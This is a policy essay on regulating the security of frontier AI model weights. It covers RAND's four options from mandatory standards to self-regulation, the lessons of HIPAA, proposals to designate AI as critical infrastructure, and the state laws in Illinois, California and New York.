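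AI companies have less reason than electricity companies to ask for enforcement of security standards. A badly run utility can black out its neighbours, so well-run utilities benefit when a regulator disciplines it. The theft of one AI developer's weights doesn't interrupt its competitors' operations. The public still depends on the company with the weakest security, because a state that wants a frontier model needs to steal only one.

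Medical records are the less encouraging case, even though the rules are compulsory. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 requires more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations to protect patients' information. In the early years, the health department relied mainly on these organisations to assess themselves, and rarely did a formal audit without a complaint or a report of a breach. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

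The department has never had enough staff to inspect them all. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% from 2010 to 2023, while incidents and complaints rose. At one point it had 60 investigators, or one for about every 17,000 organisations. In 2024 its inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to properly assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

An AI regulator would have an easier job in this respect, because few companies train frontier models. With 60 inspectors, it could assign several to each company. But it would need people who understand accelerators and model weights, and the companies it inspected could probably pay them more.

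### RAND's four options for AI

The strictest option is a law that sets mandatory standards. In the team's example, a regulator in the Commerce Department sorts developers by how much computing power they use to train a model. Those that use more than 10^26 operations must plan for attacks by states, undergo regular audits and let government testers attack their networks. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. A gap in the paperwork might bring a fine of $100,000 to $500,000. Fines for systemic failures or wilful negligence start at $10 million and grow daily, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue.

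A second option is to extend FedRAMP authorisation for federal use to AI developers. Developers that wanted government customers would need to pass an outside assessment and accept continuous monitoring. For models that handle secret data, they would need the equivalent of SL5. Outside estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3, and if these are right, neither could qualify for that tier today. Developers that did not want government customers could ignore the scheme.

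Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit outside auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. The consortium could withdraw a certificate and publicise the reason, though that risk might deter some companies from joining.

The last option is self-regulation with more government help. Agencies could help write standards, share intelligence, check staff for links to foreign spies, and test companies' defences. CISA has done such tests elsewhere. Its red team once spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences using the methods of a sophisticated state attacker, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months.

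Mitch and colleagues rate the options like this:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping the burden low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation and collaboration | Low | Low | High |

Mitch and colleagues give sensible reasons for these ratings, but the ratings are judgements made without results from AI companies. In rating compliance with mandatory standards as "high", the team also assumes a capable regulator. Many organisations did not follow HIPAA, although it is mandatory. The burden of industry certification is also uncertain, because the team rates it as low in the summary but calls it moderate in a later chapter.

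The team does not recommend a particular option. It thinks the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe AI to be and whether they trust the market to make companies secure enough.

Current US arrangements are closest to self-regulation and collaboration. NIST's drafts, the NSA's public guides, the October incident practices and the June order on access to models are formally voluntary for private developers. Section 1513 is a step towards the federal-use option because it would put security rules into defence contracts, but DoD has not published any such rules. The White House accord resembles industry certification because it includes a promise of outside auditors, but it has no common standard or certificate.

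### Can voluntary coordination do enough?

One advantage of voluntary advice is speed. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their incident practices within months of the escapes in the summer of 2026, while CMMC took almost six years to get from an act of Congress into contracts. Voluntary guidelines can also be slow, as NIST's late overlays show, but an agency can correct them without changing a law or a contract.

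Companies also know things regulators do not. Difficult security measures are not always effective, and engineers who run a cluster may find a cheaper way to get the same protection. People who helped write a standard may take it more seriously. One cybersecurity expert told the RAND team that organisations under rigid rules can treat compliance as box-ticking and assume that completing the checklist makes them secure.

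Voluntary advice is also less burdensome than law. A start-up with ten employees can skip advice that makes no sense for its systems, whereas a badly designed law could make it spend money on unsuitable measures. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily, so strict rules may protect them from competition.

Voluntary documents can later become binding through contracts, as NIST's publications may under Section 1513. An engineer who improves a NIST draft may therefore improve future contract terms, and a company that follows the draft early may have less to change once those terms apply.

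The main counterargument is that competition can discourage companies from adopting stronger security. A developer that adopts a security measure that slows its work may release its next model later than a rival that does not. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier companies who said their companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow down. Even a company that wants strong security may hesitate if it expects others not to follow. A binding rule reduces that worry if a regulator enforces it on everyone.

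Companies have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but as IAPS argues, they are likely to spend too little because they do not bear all the harm from a theft.

Adoption is also uneven. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft based their published security policies on different standards, and developers use different thresholds for when a model needs stronger protection. Some measures have no detailed standard for developers to adopt. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's earlier study with five established sets of standards and guidance and found gaps in newer areas, such as limits on how fast a model's output can leave the system and monitoring of what programs do with the weights.

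Companies make limited use of some of the help governments offer. In a 2019 survey of security staff whose organisations used threat intelligence, only 15% to 18% named a government programme as their main source. One industry expert told the RAND team that the government shared too much technical data that companies could often get on their own, and too few of the broad assessments that help executives make decisions.

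Agencies also need enough staff to coordinate with companies, and free testing does not help an AI company if the testers have no time for it. Government red teams have long struggled to recruit and keep staff, and CISA's red team shrank after efficiency reviews in early 2025. Mitch and colleagues cite a news report in which one tester said that the government had cancelled the contract for a team of about 100. Alger reported that CISA also began to roll back services for critical infrastructure in 2026.

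Voluntary coordination therefore seems reasonable for writing standards but unreliable for getting every company to follow them. The case for it would be more convincing if companies' security were already close to what their own policies call for, but the gaps Anthropic has admitted suggest that even the leading companies are still far from that.

### Who is in charge?

Several agencies deal with AI companies, and people in industry told the RAND team that the number of contacts was confusing. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes part of the problem to the fact that AI is not a designated critical infrastructure sector.

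US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Each designated sector has a lead agency that coordinates the government's work with companies and helps them manage risks. AI has no such agency, nor does it have protection standards that match its importance or sector-wide arrangements for sharing information.

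CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector. Its parts must have a common function, their disruption must do serious harm, existing rules must leave important risks unmanaged, and designating it a sector must be likely to help. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI passes all four. It points out that many services depend on models from a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it.

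In 2024 the government rejected similar requests to designate space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology). Officials said space systems were already part of many other sectors and the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no existing regulator is equipped to handle AI's risks and that AI faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights.

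The argument about threats is stronger than the argument about overlap. Many AI data centres belong to technology companies, and CISA already leads the government's work with the information-technology sector. A separate designation would still be useful if it made one agency responsible for protecting model weights, which are easy to overlook in a sector that also includes office software.

The group also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force that would audit the physical, cyber and staff security of AI data centres. The task force would then work with companies on enforceable standards. CISA and NIST's AI centre would publish security baselines, and the defence research agency DARPA would fund the technology needed to meet them.

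A lead agency would reduce confusion, but designation alone would not give it the power to fine a company with poor security. Chemicals are a designated sector, yet CISA lost the power to enforce its rules for chemical plants when the law authorizing them expired. Congress would have to grant enforcement power for AI and fund auditors.

### State laws on model weights

California, New York and Illinois now require some security measures by law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40%. A developer may find it simpler to follow their rules everywhere than to treat customers in those states differently.

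The newest law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In 2027 a large developer has to file a statement with details such as its offices and main owners. From 1 January 2028 it must also publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or alteration by staff or outsiders.

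California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes much the same approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists protections for model weights among the core requirements that Illinois shares with California and New York.

Illinois does not set a minimum level of protection for model weights. A company could comply by publishing and following a framework that would stop only ordinary criminals. But the Act forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework, so a promise published under the Act has more legal force than a voluntary one. Competitors and journalists can also compare the frameworks, although companies may remove details that would help an attacker.

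The states differ mainly on independent audits. Illinois requires large developers to have one every year, while California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may ban copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

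These audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own security plan. They are less likely to reveal that the plan is too weak, because the auditor's main task is to judge whether the company has complied with the Act. The Act requires the auditor to have access to experts in frontier model safety, but it does not require experience in defending data centres. It applies to companies that train frontier models, so a cloud provider that only stores the weights has no direct duty under it to protect them.

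Illinois uses the same computing threshold as the top tier in RAND's example of mandatory standards, but requires much less. RAND's standards would require baseline controls that roughly match SL3, and companies in the top tier would also have to show that they could protect their model weights from nation-states.

Federal agencies could eventually take over some of this work. A developer can comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state recognises as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits and meet other conditions.

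### What would show that security has improved?

The most direct evidence would be a fall in thefts and sabotage at companies that adopt a standard, compared with companies that do not. But there are so few frontier developers that even a large improvement would be hard to detect. Suppose six developers each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, independently of one another, and a new standard halves that risk. The chance of a year with no thefts would rise from 53% to 74%, so a year without thefts would be only weak evidence that the standard had worked.

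The number of known incidents can also be a misleading measure of security. A company that improves its monitoring will probably discover more intrusions, so it may appear less secure as its security gets better. A skilled spy may also copy a model's weights without anyone noticing.

Repeated tests would provide better data. The same team could attack each company every year and try to reach a file that stands in for the model weights. The team would record how far it got, how long the attack took and when the defenders noticed. Researchers could then compare companies that adopted a standard early with those that adopted it later. They would have to allow for improvements in the team's tools, or a company that had become more secure might seem to have made no progress.

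The testers could publish combined results without naming anyone. In October 2023 the NSA and CISA did something similar by listing ten common security mistakes their teams had found at large organisations. Unlike a list, regular figures on how often such mistakes occur could show whether a standard reduces them.

RAND's version of mandatory standards would produce much of this information. Developers would report each quarter how quickly they detected and responded to intrusions, government testers would report their results, and the regulator would publish an anonymized summary every year. No public body appears to collect comparable figures from AI companies today. The October incident practices are voluntary and not designed to count thefts of weights.

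The health department publishes a list of medical-data breaches that affect more than 500 people, which is a partial model for AI. A similar list for AI would need a different threshold, because the theft of one file could matter a great deal even if no customer lost any data.

Illinois will require developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, and the state must publish its first combined summary of these reports by 1 January 2029. But under the Act, the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company would probably not have to report that a foreign state had copied its best model if nobody was hurt.
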